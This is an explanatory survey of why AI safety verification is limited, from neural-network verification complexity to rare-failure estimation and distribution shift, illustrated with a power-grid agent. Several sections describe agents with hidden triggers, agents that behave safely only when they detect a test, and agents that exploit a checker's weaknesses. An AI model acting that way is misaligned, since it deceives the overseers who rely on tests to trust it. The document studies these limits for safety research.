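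Any checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must use at least about m bits, minus a constant that depends on the checker. Melo and colleagues argue that inspecting a computer requires a "much larger computer", which in turn requires a still larger one to inspect it. But running time is a greater obstacle than memory. For a program without outside input, about twice the program's memory is enough, because the checker needs m bits to simulate the program and another m bits to count its steps.

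### Random programs and hostile programs

The budget theorem relies on programs written to defeat a particular checker. Pérez-Acle tested how often ordinary programs defeat one by generating 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of those broke the rule within a few steps. An 8-step test passed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2 per cent of those with 24. At that longer length, the share fell to 2.9 per cent with a 16-step test and 0.2 per cent with a 32-step test. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

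Longer tests did not solve every problem. Pérez-Acle's confidentiality test compared what a program had published under two values of a secret. It wrongly rejected up to 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs of a given length, however long it ran. In the runs that Pérez-Acle examined, all the wrongly rejected programs published the same endless sequence under both values but at different speeds, so the two records never matched when the test stopped.

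These results support Pérez-Acle's view that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones, at least among short random programs. However, the figures leave out programs that none of the methods could settle, which would include any with very late violations. An AI agent that learns which control scripts the gatekeeper accepts might also produce one that exploits the gatekeeper's weaknesses, even if nobody asked it to.

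### The size of the verifier

Pérez-Acle showed that every sound rulebook of n bits fails to approve some safe program of about n bits. A rulebook can still handle programs longer than itself. For example, the rule "approve any program without an instruction to open a breaker" is a few words long and correctly approves programs of any length.

The result assumes that the rulebook is sound, that programs can run without a time limit, and that they can refer to their own code. The estimate of n bits also assumes a programming language in which self-reference adds only a fixed amount of code. In less efficient languages, the missed program may be longer.

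Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, derives a different limit from the information content of what the verifier must judge. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because any description of it would be about as long as the record itself.

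Hasan combines an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow into one string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x. By Hasan's theorem, if a formal system T proves only true statements and a computer can list its proofs, then for every sufficiently large n, T cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

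Suppose T could prove such a statement. A short program could search the proofs in T until it found a proof that K(x) > n for some x, then print that x. This program needs only a description of T and the number n, so its length is a constant plus about log n bits. For large n that is less than n, so x would have a description shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

Hasan's theorem rules out a proof that x is both compliant and complex, but such a proof can be impossible simply because the complexity cannot be proved. The theorem therefore does not show, as Hasan concludes, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. Suppose x contains a million random demand readings and a list of the agent's commands, and the policy forbids opening breaker 12. An inspector can prove compliance by reading the list, however complex the readings are. Hasan's recommendation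 to attach a proof of compliance to each output relies on such proofs being available.

The paper also assumes that compliant cases are common, meaning that for infinitely many lengths m, at least a fixed fraction 2<sup>−d</sup> of all m-bit strings comply. Fewer than 2<sup>m−d</sup> strings have complexity below m − d, so at least one compliant string of each such length has complexity of at least m − d. This shows that complex compliant cases exist, but not that they lack proofs. If a policy's compliant cases are not confirmable, some of them do lack proofs, but this follows from the halting problem without using complexity.

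### Why exact checks of neural networks are hard

Most trained AI systems are neural networks, which always halt on a single input, so the difficulty of checking one pass depends on how much computation it takes. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum s of its inputs and outputs ReLU(s), which equals s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. An exact verifier must determine whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output.

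Deciding whether any inputs to a ReLU network make its outputs satisfy given bounds is at least as hard as SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. A formula can be turned into a network with one input for each variable, ranging from 0 for false to 1 for true. Each clause gets a neuron that, when the inputs are all 0 or 1, outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the clause "A or not B or C", this neuron computes ReLU(B − A − C). The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so for these inputs it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x, which is zero when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. The formula can therefore be made true exactly when some choice of inputs makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

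A fast exact verifier would therefore solve SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. This makes exact verification NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all networks unless P = NP. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in an earlier proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. An earlier version of their work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), notes that practical networks easily meet the conditions for hardness. The difficulty comes from the bend in ReLU. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that if neurons only pass on their weighted sums, the problem reduces to linear programming, which has fast algorithms.

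Each ReLU neuron is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs the sum it computes from its inputs. As long as no neuron switches, the network is a linear function, and a set of inputs over which this holds is called a linear region. A network with k neurons has at most 2<sup>k</sup> combinations of on and off, but the number of regions also depends on how the neurons are arranged. With one input and a single layer of 40 neurons, there are at most 41 regions, because each neuron adds at most one bend.

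The same 40 neurons can produce far more regions when arranged in 20 layers of two. Suppose each pair computes 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each further layer doubles the number of rises and falls, so 20 layers produce 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, regions. Melo and colleagues suggest checking a network region by region instead of input by input, but a deep network can still have far too many regions to check.

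### What verification tools can handle

Practical tools avoid examining every region when they can. They calculate a range that must contain each neuron's output, then use it to calculate ranges for the next layer. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0. But a tool that tracks only the two ranges finds that the output lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.6. If it splits the inputs at ½, it finds a range from −½ to ½ for each half, and the proof succeeds. Splitting can make a tool complete, but the number of cases may grow exponentially.

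*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting choice between incomplete and complete verification methods. Incomplete methods can calculate sound bounds in polynomial time but may fail to approve a safe network, while complete methods can settle every case but may take too long. The paper also states that any complete verifier needs exponential time on some families of networks. NP-hardness alone does not imply this, and an unconditional proof of it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

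The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared such tools every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. The following examples from 2026 illustrate the networks and properties involved.

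| Task | Parameters | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule throughout a range of flight conditions |
| Certifying small control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions hold at every point of a bounded state space |
| Predicting settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | Violations of physical limits stay small when demand is close to a known case |
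| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays correct when every pixel may change very slightly |
| Classifying photographs with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | The label stays correct when between one pixel and all 150,528 input values may change |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. A deliberately simple tool settled 46 per cent. These percentages apply to a chosen set of problems, each with a time limit, and do not measure how often verification would succeed on networks in general.

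A tool's verdict is also weaker evidence than a certificate. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for another leading tool, NeuralSAT. They hope to eventually require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network close to a safety limit may behave differently when run than it does in the proof.

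### From competition networks to frontier models

NP-hardness does not determine how difficult a particular trained network is to verify. For one set of competition problems, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make verification easier. The verifier α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. On one task, using a wider network raised the failure rate from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent, but on another it made almost no difference. Another competition entry, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. The difficulty therefore depends on a network's internal arrangement as well as on its size and behaviour.

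Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, are much larger than the networks in the competition. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGGNet-16 and over two million times as many as the largest of the competition's small vision transformers. GPT-3 was also a transformer, a more complicated design than VGGNet-16. Ladner and colleagues explain that the people who proposed the vision transformers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Researchers have begun work on verifying larger language models, and the competition report cites a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers on methods for GPT models.

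The properties would also have to change. Most competition problems concern a range of numbers around a known input, but a language model reads text, and two prompts that differ by one word can have opposite meanings. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments) has 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. That number is finite, as the original objection requires, but no inspector could try every prompt. A proof would have to cover huge groups of prompts at once, and someone would have to specify which responses are acceptable for each group.

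The power-grid problems in the competition are closer to what the government needs, but each involves checking a single prediction for demand near a known case. A blackout can develop over many decisions, with the grid responding to each one. Some tools, such as CORA, can analyze this kind of feedback loop. CORA can check whether a neural network controlling a car keeps a safe distance for a limited time. It needs a mathematical model of how the car moves, and a proof about the grid agent would need a similar model of the grid.

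## What testing and inspection cannot reveal about rare failures

When a network is too large for an exact proof, inspectors can still run it many times and count its failures. This finds common failures quickly, but rare ones take far more tests. Tests also reveal little about conditions they don't include.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the grid agent fails each test independently with probability p. It then passes m tests in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>. If it passes all m, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)<sup>m</sup> = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 100,000 tests without a failure, an inspector can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the agent fails less than about once in 33,000 tests.

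The same equation gives the number of tests that an inspector needs for a good chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance of a failure | Tests for a 99% chance | Time for the 95% figure at one test per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,996 | 4,606 | 50 minutes |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 35 days |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 95 years |

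For a grid agent that makes one decision per second, a 35-day trial without errors is barely enough to rule out an error rate of one in a million. Even that assumes the tests are independent, and an inspector learns much less from a thousand runs of nearly the same summer afternoon than from a thousand different days.

Engineers faced this problem in aviation long before AI. Flight-critical components of commercial aircraft should have at most a 10<sup>−9</sup> probability of failing in a 10-hour flight. To demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion flights without a failure, or 3.4 million years of flying. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such reliability for software. Models that extrapolate from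 the rate at which testers find and fix errors still required too much testing. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, which runs several separately written versions of a program in case one fails.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged a similar limit in the same year, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical class of software, but cautions that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

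### Rare failures in language models

A language model usually picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so it can refuse a request once and give a harmful answer the next time. Each request therefore has its own failure rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. When the researchers took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to 1.0 per cent of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 1.6 per cent. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, these figures rose to 27.1 and 74.0 per cent.

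Another model judged which answers were harmful, so part of the increase may come from its mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63 per cent of requests even if none were harmful. The judging model's error rate on Olmo-3-7B's answers must have been well below that, because only 17.9 per cent of requests to Olmo-3-7B produced a flagged answer. The main finding, that testing a single answer per request misses failures that appear after thousands of tries, seems safe.

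Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

### Failures that are rare in tests but common in use

The arithmetic so far assumes that a failure is as common in tests as in use. Srivastava drops this assumption and considers an agent that behaves unsafely only on certain inputs, called triggers, and exactly like a safe agent on all others. Three numbers describe the situation:

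- ε is the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in actual use is a trigger.
- L is the loss gap, meaning the difference between the agent's average loss on triggers and its average loss on other inputs. Losses run from 0 to 1.

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and then used where it snows on nearly every trip. Similarly, a grid agent might misjudge situations in which the line to a neighbouring country runs at full load. These situations might be rare in the test data but could become routine once a new power station opens.

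The inspector wants to estimate the agent's average loss in use. Srivastava proves a lower bound on the error of any such estimate by comparing a safe agent with an unsafe one:

1. In use, the average losses of the two agents differ by at least δL.
2. The inspector draws m test inputs at random. With probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, none of them is a trigger, and both agents then produce the same results.
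3. The inspector therefore gives the same estimate for both. Wherever this estimate lies, it is at least δL/2 away from the true value for one of the two agents.
4. If the agent is equally likely to be either one, the inspector is wrong by that much at least half the time. The average error is at least ½ × δL/2 × (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, or (δL/4)(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. The error in the worse of the two cases cannot be smaller than the average.

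Suppose one test input in a million is a trigger, half of all inputs in use are triggers, and the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. With 100,000 tests, (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup> is about 0.905, so by Srivastava's bound the error is at least about 0.11. A slightly sharper argument doubles this to about 0.23. When no trigger appears, the errors for the two agents add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2. The true loss is either 0 or 0.5, so an inspector who ran no tests and reported 0.25 would never be wrong by more than 0.25. 100,000 tests are therefore almost worthless against this pair of agents. After three million tests, (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup> falls to 0.05 and Srivastava's bound to about 0.006, because a trigger has probably appeared by then.

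The size of the bound depends on the gap between δ and ε. If triggers were as rare in use as in tests, the same calculation would give an error of only about 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Srivastava also notes that the bounds concern worst-case agents and do not imply that typical trained models contain hidden triggers. The bounds show how wrong an inspector could be if they had no other reason to rule out such agents.

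An inspector can also choose each test based on earlier results, as people do when they search for weaknesses. Srivastava proves that this does not help in the worst case. The proof uses a hash function to scatter the triggers so evenly that every new query hits one with probability ε, whatever the inspector has learned. The error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for the numbers above.

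This adaptive bound is much weaker than the bound for random tests because it contains ε where the other has δ. It has ε because, as Srivastava explains, a hash function that scatters the triggers evenly over all inputs also scatters them evenly over the inputs that occur in use, so the expected trigger rate there is also ε. The construction therefore cannot by itself make δ much larger than ε. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, however, unsafe behaviour can be common in use and still escape every efficient black-box test.

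### Behaviour that fits several norms

One grid agent might aim to keep every customer supplied, while another aims to keep alarms off the control room's display. While the sensors work, both send the same commands, because an overloaded line also sets off an alarm. If a sensor fails and an overload no longer appears on the display, only the first agent responds. An inspector who tests only with working sensors therefore cannot tell which agent the government has bought.

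Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls this problem normative indistinguishability. The main theorem assumes that the inspector observes a finite set of situations, that the agent's behaviour may depend on cues connected with testing, and that two different norms produce the same behaviour in every observed situation but not elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of behaviour within that set can identify the agent's norm. This conclusion follows almost directly from the last assumption. The theorem does not establish whether such a pair of norms exists for a particular agent, and repeating the same kind of test would not settle it. New kinds of test, such as one with a broken sensor, can distinguish some norms, but others may still produce the same behaviour throughout the larger set.

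The cue can be any feature that is more common in tests than in use, such as unusually tidy data. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes agents that depend on such a cue by accident, because their training data always contained it, from agents that use it to pursue different aims when nobody is testing them. Both kinds can produce the same test results and the same unsafe behaviour in use.

A simulation illustrates how large the difference can be. Santos-Grueiro placed agents on a 10 × 10 grid of squares with deadly lava and a bridge to cross. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surrounded the bridge, but in the layouts that stood for real use they were present only half the time. One agent always avoided the lava. Another avoided it when it saw guardrails and otherwise took a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, the agents failed at these rates:

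| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The careless agent did slightly better in the tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. Santos-Grueiro wrote the agent's rule by hand, so the simulation shows what such a rule would do but not how often training produces one.

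To show that a language model can learn a rule of this kind, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. On new prompts, it always chose the intended label when the announcement used the wording from training. When the announcement was reworded, it chose the intended label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases. Two thirds of its outputs in those cases contained no valid label, so most of the failures do not reveal which rule the model was following. The experiment shows that ordinary training can create behaviour that depends on a test cue, although in this model the behaviour was closely tied to particular words.

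That model learned the rule because a researcher trained it to. Santos-Grueiro also cites earlier studies in which language models changed their behaviour in assessments or exploited the measure used to assess them. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, even if inspectors run millions of tests.

More realistic tests do limit the problem. Suppose test and use are equally likely beforehand, and the agent's inputs carry I nats of information about which one it is in (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any set of actions can then differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 0.1. To guarantee a difference of at most one in a million, the inspector would have to reduce I to 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. Simulated weather, demand and operators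 would rarely match the real ones that closely.

### What access to the inside changes

Srivastava's lower bounds apply to inspectors who see only inputs and outputs. An inspector with access to the agent's internal activity could build a probe, a program that reads this activity and predicts whether the agent is treating an input as a trigger. Srivastava defines the probe's quality as γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1. Sensitivity is the share of triggers that the probe flags, and specificity is the share of other inputs that it does not flag. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and one that guesses at random has γ = 0.

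With such a probe, the inspector can estimate the average loss in use to within a tolerance ε<sub>R</sub>, with a probability of error of at most η, from

m ≥ (18 / (γ²ε<sub>R</sub>²)) × ln(12/η)

test inputs and the same number of inputs from actual use. The trigger rate ε does not appear in this formula, so triggers can be very rare in tests without raising the number of samples. If the probe has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, γ is 0.8, and about 15,400 samples of each kind are enough for a tolerance of 0.1 and an error probability of 5 per cent. With γ = 0.2, the inspector needs 16 times as many. For a tolerance of one in a million, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> samples even with the better probe, so it offers little help with very small risks.

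This approach also relies heavily on samples from actual use. An inspector who had them and could score the outcomes would not need a probe. By a standard inequality, the average loss over about 185 such samples would lie within 0.1 of the true value with 95 per cent probability. But no such samples exist before the grid agent goes into service. A probe is more useful where the inputs are available but the harm would show up too late to score.

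The inspector also has to know how reliably the probe detects triggers, but measuring this requires examples of triggers, which the inspector lacks. Developers can plant artificial triggers in a copy of the agent and check whether the probe finds them, but a trigger that arose in training may leave different traces.

False alarms are a further difficulty when triggers are rare. Suppose a probe flags 99 per cent of triggers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other inputs. If one input in a million is a trigger, the probe raises about 10,000 false alarms for every trigger it catches. Inspectors could still use it to decide which inputs to examine more closely, but they could not assume that a flagged input was a trigger.

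Interpretability research, which studies how a network's internal activity produces its behaviour, might give inspectors better evidence than a single probe. It might distinguish the agent that cares about customers from the one that cares about the display, although both give the same commands. Santos-Grueiro regards this as a possible way around the theorem, since it adds evidence beyond behaviour. But showing that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment, and not to a shortcut that holds only under test conditions, is an open problem, according to Santos-Grueiro. Researchers usually identify such features by watching a network at work, so this evidence carries some of the same uncertainty about unobserved situations.

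### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) formalizes the problem as estimating the probability of a failure, given a distribution of inputs and a rule that classifies each output as a failure or not. If this probability is far below 1/n, n random samples will almost always contain no failures, and the estimate will be zero whether the true value is 10<sup>−10</sup> or 10<sup>−20</sup>. Methods published in 2026 are meant to give better estimates with the same amount of computation.

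Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it, collect harmful answers from that version, and calculate how likely the original model was to produce each one. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Direct sampling with 500 answers would miss a failure that rare 95 per cent of the time.

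The method works well only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. A harmful answer that both versions hardly ever produce will still be missing from the sample. The estimate also applies only to one exact request, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. They used the statistics of extreme values to predict the average and worst risk across requests they had not tested. This prediction relies on the new requests resembling the tested ones.

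Liu and colleagues leave the model unaltered. They have it write many answers at once, pausing at several points to sort the unfinished answers into groups and continue more copies of those that seem to be heading towards a failure. They weight each copy so that the final estimate is correct on average, however they choose the groups. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, as estimated from more than a million direct samples. The best versions of the method used 14,336 samples per run and averaged between 1.25 and 1.29 × 10<sup>−5</sup> over 40 runs. Individual runs were much less reliable, with a standard deviation of about 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, larger than the probability itself. Even so, the method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

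The two best versions grouped unfinished answers by the model's internal activity at first and by a toxicity score later. A version that used only the toxicity score was less efficient than direct sampling. Internal activity therefore carried useful information about how an answer would turn out. Relying on it was also safer here than in a probe, because a misleading signal would waste samples but not bias the estimate.

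Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of widening the definition of a failure after collecting the samples. Their method could reuse the old samples, and three of its four versions stayed within 3 per cent of the reference probability of failure for the widest definition. Two methods whose sampling had targeted failures under the old definition underestimated the new probability by about 60 per cent. This matters for catastrophes because a government may recognise a new kind of blackout only after the tests are over.

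In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated probabilities between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup> by breaking a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If each of nine steps has a probability of one in ten given the step before, the whole event has a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>, but estimating each step takes only a modest number of samples. They applied this method to the internal activity of transformers with one to four layers, estimating the probability that the model would output a particular token after a string of random ones.

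Parulekar and Liu checked such estimates against reference values from more than four billion direct samples. Even these contained only about four cases of an event with a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>, so the reference values were themselves uncertain by nearly half. The new method was less biased than an older one that tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, but the older method scored better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, as a regulator worried about catastrophe might. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as empirical estimation, not safety certification. It depends on an assumed distribution of internal activity, and some of the internal states it explores may not correspond to any possible input.

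The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the risk of rare failures without finding any input that causes one. The method would trace how the distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the network, layer by layer. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be strongly active at once, and each is strongly active 1 per cent of the time. If they are independent, the probability is (1/100)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>, which is too small to measure by sampling.

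The result in this example depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If one internal signal switched on all 20 features whenever the agent judged that nobody was testing it, the probability would be 1 per cent. A useful method would have to discover that connection, and the Center hopes that this is possible. It argues that an agent that only pretends to be safe would have a higher risk than a safe one even in tests, because it would occasionally mistake a test for real use. When the Center published the proposal, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling, and it did not know how to build a detector that reliably recognised catastrophic outputs.

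In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Center reported a case in which analysis beat sampling (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). They studied simple networks with randomly chosen weights. Their method calculates the averages and correlations of the neurons' outputs in each layer, along with higher-order corrections, without running any inputs through the network. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30 per cent, whereas direct sampling with the same computation is less accurate than guessing zero.

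These networks had four hidden layers with 256 neurons each. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions of the method did worse than sampling. The method's accuracy also depends on the weights being random, which they no longer are after training. Wu and colleagues list extending the method to trained networks as an open problem, and they expect it to require a record of how training shaped the weights. The grid agent is a trained network, and the present method cannot detect the kind of structure that training produces, such as an unsafe rule.

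## Why a guarantee depends on the environment it was proved for

The estimates of rare failures described above depend on a particular distribution of inputs, and a proof about the grid agent depends on a particular model of the grid. If conditions change, both may stop applying even though the agent is the same. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used.

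### Four kinds of shift

Suppose the grid agent uses a classifier to label each planned switching operation as safe or dangerous. Its environment can change in at least four ways.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | A heatwave pushes demand beyond anything in the test data, but a given operation under given conditions still has the same result |
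| Label shift | How often each outcome occurs | During a drought, with little hydropower, dangerous operations become more common but look the same as before |
| Conditional shift | The relation between input and outcome | A repair crew fits a weaker cable without updating the records, so a load that used to be safe now overheats the line |
| Feedback shift | Conditions that the system itself creates | The agent saves money by running lines close to their limits, which human operators rarely did |

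A feedback shift can take any of the other three forms. An agent that can tell when it is being tested may also behave differently once deployed, even if nothing else about its surroundings changes.

Label shift can raise the risk even if the classifier's accuracy on each kind of operation stays the same. Suppose it wrongly approves 1 per cent of dangerous operations and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of safe ones. If one operation in 1,000 is dangerous, about one in 99,000 approved operations will be dangerous. If one in ten is dangerous, the figure rises to about one in 900.

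Conditional shift is often the hardest to notice. The readings from the line with the weaker cable may look normal until it fails.

### A bound on the risk in a new environment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how much a classifier's error rate can rise when its environment changes. They call the original environment the source and the new one the target. Let h be the classifier and H the set of classifiers that the training method could have produced. Then

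R<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ R<sub>S</sub>(h) + ½d + λ

- R<sub>S</sub>(h) and R<sub>T</sub>(h) are the probabilities that h gives a wrong answer in the source and in the target.
- d is the divergence between the two environments. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of inputs in the source and on some share in the target. The largest difference between these shares, over all pairs in H, is ½d.
- λ is the lowest total of source risk and target risk that any single classifier in H achieves.

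The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves this lowest total:

1. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree in the target at most ½d more often than in the source.
3. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most R<sub>S</sub>(h) + R<sub>S</sub>(h*).
4. Adding these terms gives the bound, because R<sub>S</sub>(h*) + R<sub>T</sub>(h*) = λ.

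Suppose tests have established that the grid classifier is wrong once in a million operations, so R<sub>S</sub>(h) = 10<sup>−6</sup>. If ½d is 0.01 and λ is 0, the bound on the risk in the new environment is 0.010001, or about 1 per cent. At one operation per second, this bound would allow 864 errors a day instead of about one every 12 days.

The true risk may be much lower than the bound, but it can also be close to it. If a new link to a neighbouring country produces 1 per cent of all operations and the classifier gets every one of them wrong, the classifier's overall risk is about 1 per cent. To guarantee a risk of at most two in a million, the government would need a half-divergence of at most one in a million. Extra testing in the old environment would not help, because it reduces only the first term of the bound.

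Inspectors can estimate the divergence without knowing the outcomes, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the divergence. However, Ben-David and colleagues add a term for sampling error that is far too large for catastrophic risks. Even if H is simple enough to have a VC dimension of 10 (a measure of how flexible its classifiers are), a million inputs from each environment leave a sampling term of about 0.07. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 10<sup>16</sup> inputs from each.

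### What inputs without outcomes cannot reveal

Measuring λ requires outcomes from the target, and the government has none before it switches the agent on. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that shows how much these missing outcomes matter. The version below applies it to the grid, with 1,000 readings in each environment.

Suppose a meter reports demand in whole megawatts. In the source, the readings are the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999, and an operation is safe at all of them. In the target, the readings are the even numbers from 0 to 1,998, and the operation is dangerous at all of them. Each classifier in H labels the operation dangerous below a single threshold and safe otherwise. The classifier that labels every reading safe is never wrong in the source and always wrong in the target.

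The inputs show almost no sign of this. Any range of readings contains nearly the same share of the odd readings as of the even ones, so ½d is only 0.001. The shift is also purely covariate, because one rule ("safe at odd readings, dangerous at even ones") holds in both environments. The problem comes entirely from λ, which is 0.999.

Suppose instead that the operation is safe at even readings too. Then λ is 0 and the classifier is always right. The inspector has the same data in both cases, namely odd readings with outcomes and even readings without them. Any prediction a classifier makes for an even reading is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100 per cent and at least one is 50 per cent or more. The paper proves a general version of this result for every learning method that lacks outcomes from the target.

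We know enough about how power grids work to expect that a real one won't alternate between safe and dangerous with every megawatt. An inspector who relies on that expectation has added an assumption about the environment.

### When a certificate transfers

Gokavarapu and colleagues try to replace λ with quantities that an inspector can compute or choose in advance. They make three assumptions:

- The relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.
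- The inputs move by at most ρ. This is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the source inputs to turn them into the target inputs.
- For a fixed outcome, the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. The tools that calculate bounds on a network's outputs can also supply L.

The risk in the new environment, R<sub>T</sub>, is at most R<sub>S</sub> + ρL, where R<sub>S</sub> is the risk in the original environment, ρ is the average shift in the inputs between the two, and L is the most the loss can change per unit of shift. If demand readings shift by 10 megawatts on average and the loss changes by at most 0.001 per megawatt, a risk of one in a million in the original environment guarantees only that the risk in the new one is at most about 1 per cent.

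The example of odd and even readings contradicts this result. The classifier that always answers "safe" never changes its output, so L is 0 and the bound implies that its risk can't rise. Yet a shift of one megawatt raises its risk from 0 to 1, even though the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The error in the proof is a step that compares the losses at two inputs as if the outcomes had the same probabilities at both.

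The proof works if we also assume that the probability of danger changes by at most K per megawatt. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound then becomes R<sub>S</sub> + ρ(L + K). An inspector can calculate L from the network, but K is a property of the grid and may be very large in places. For example, a protective relay disconnects a line as soon as the current passes a set limit, so a small change in load can have a large effect.

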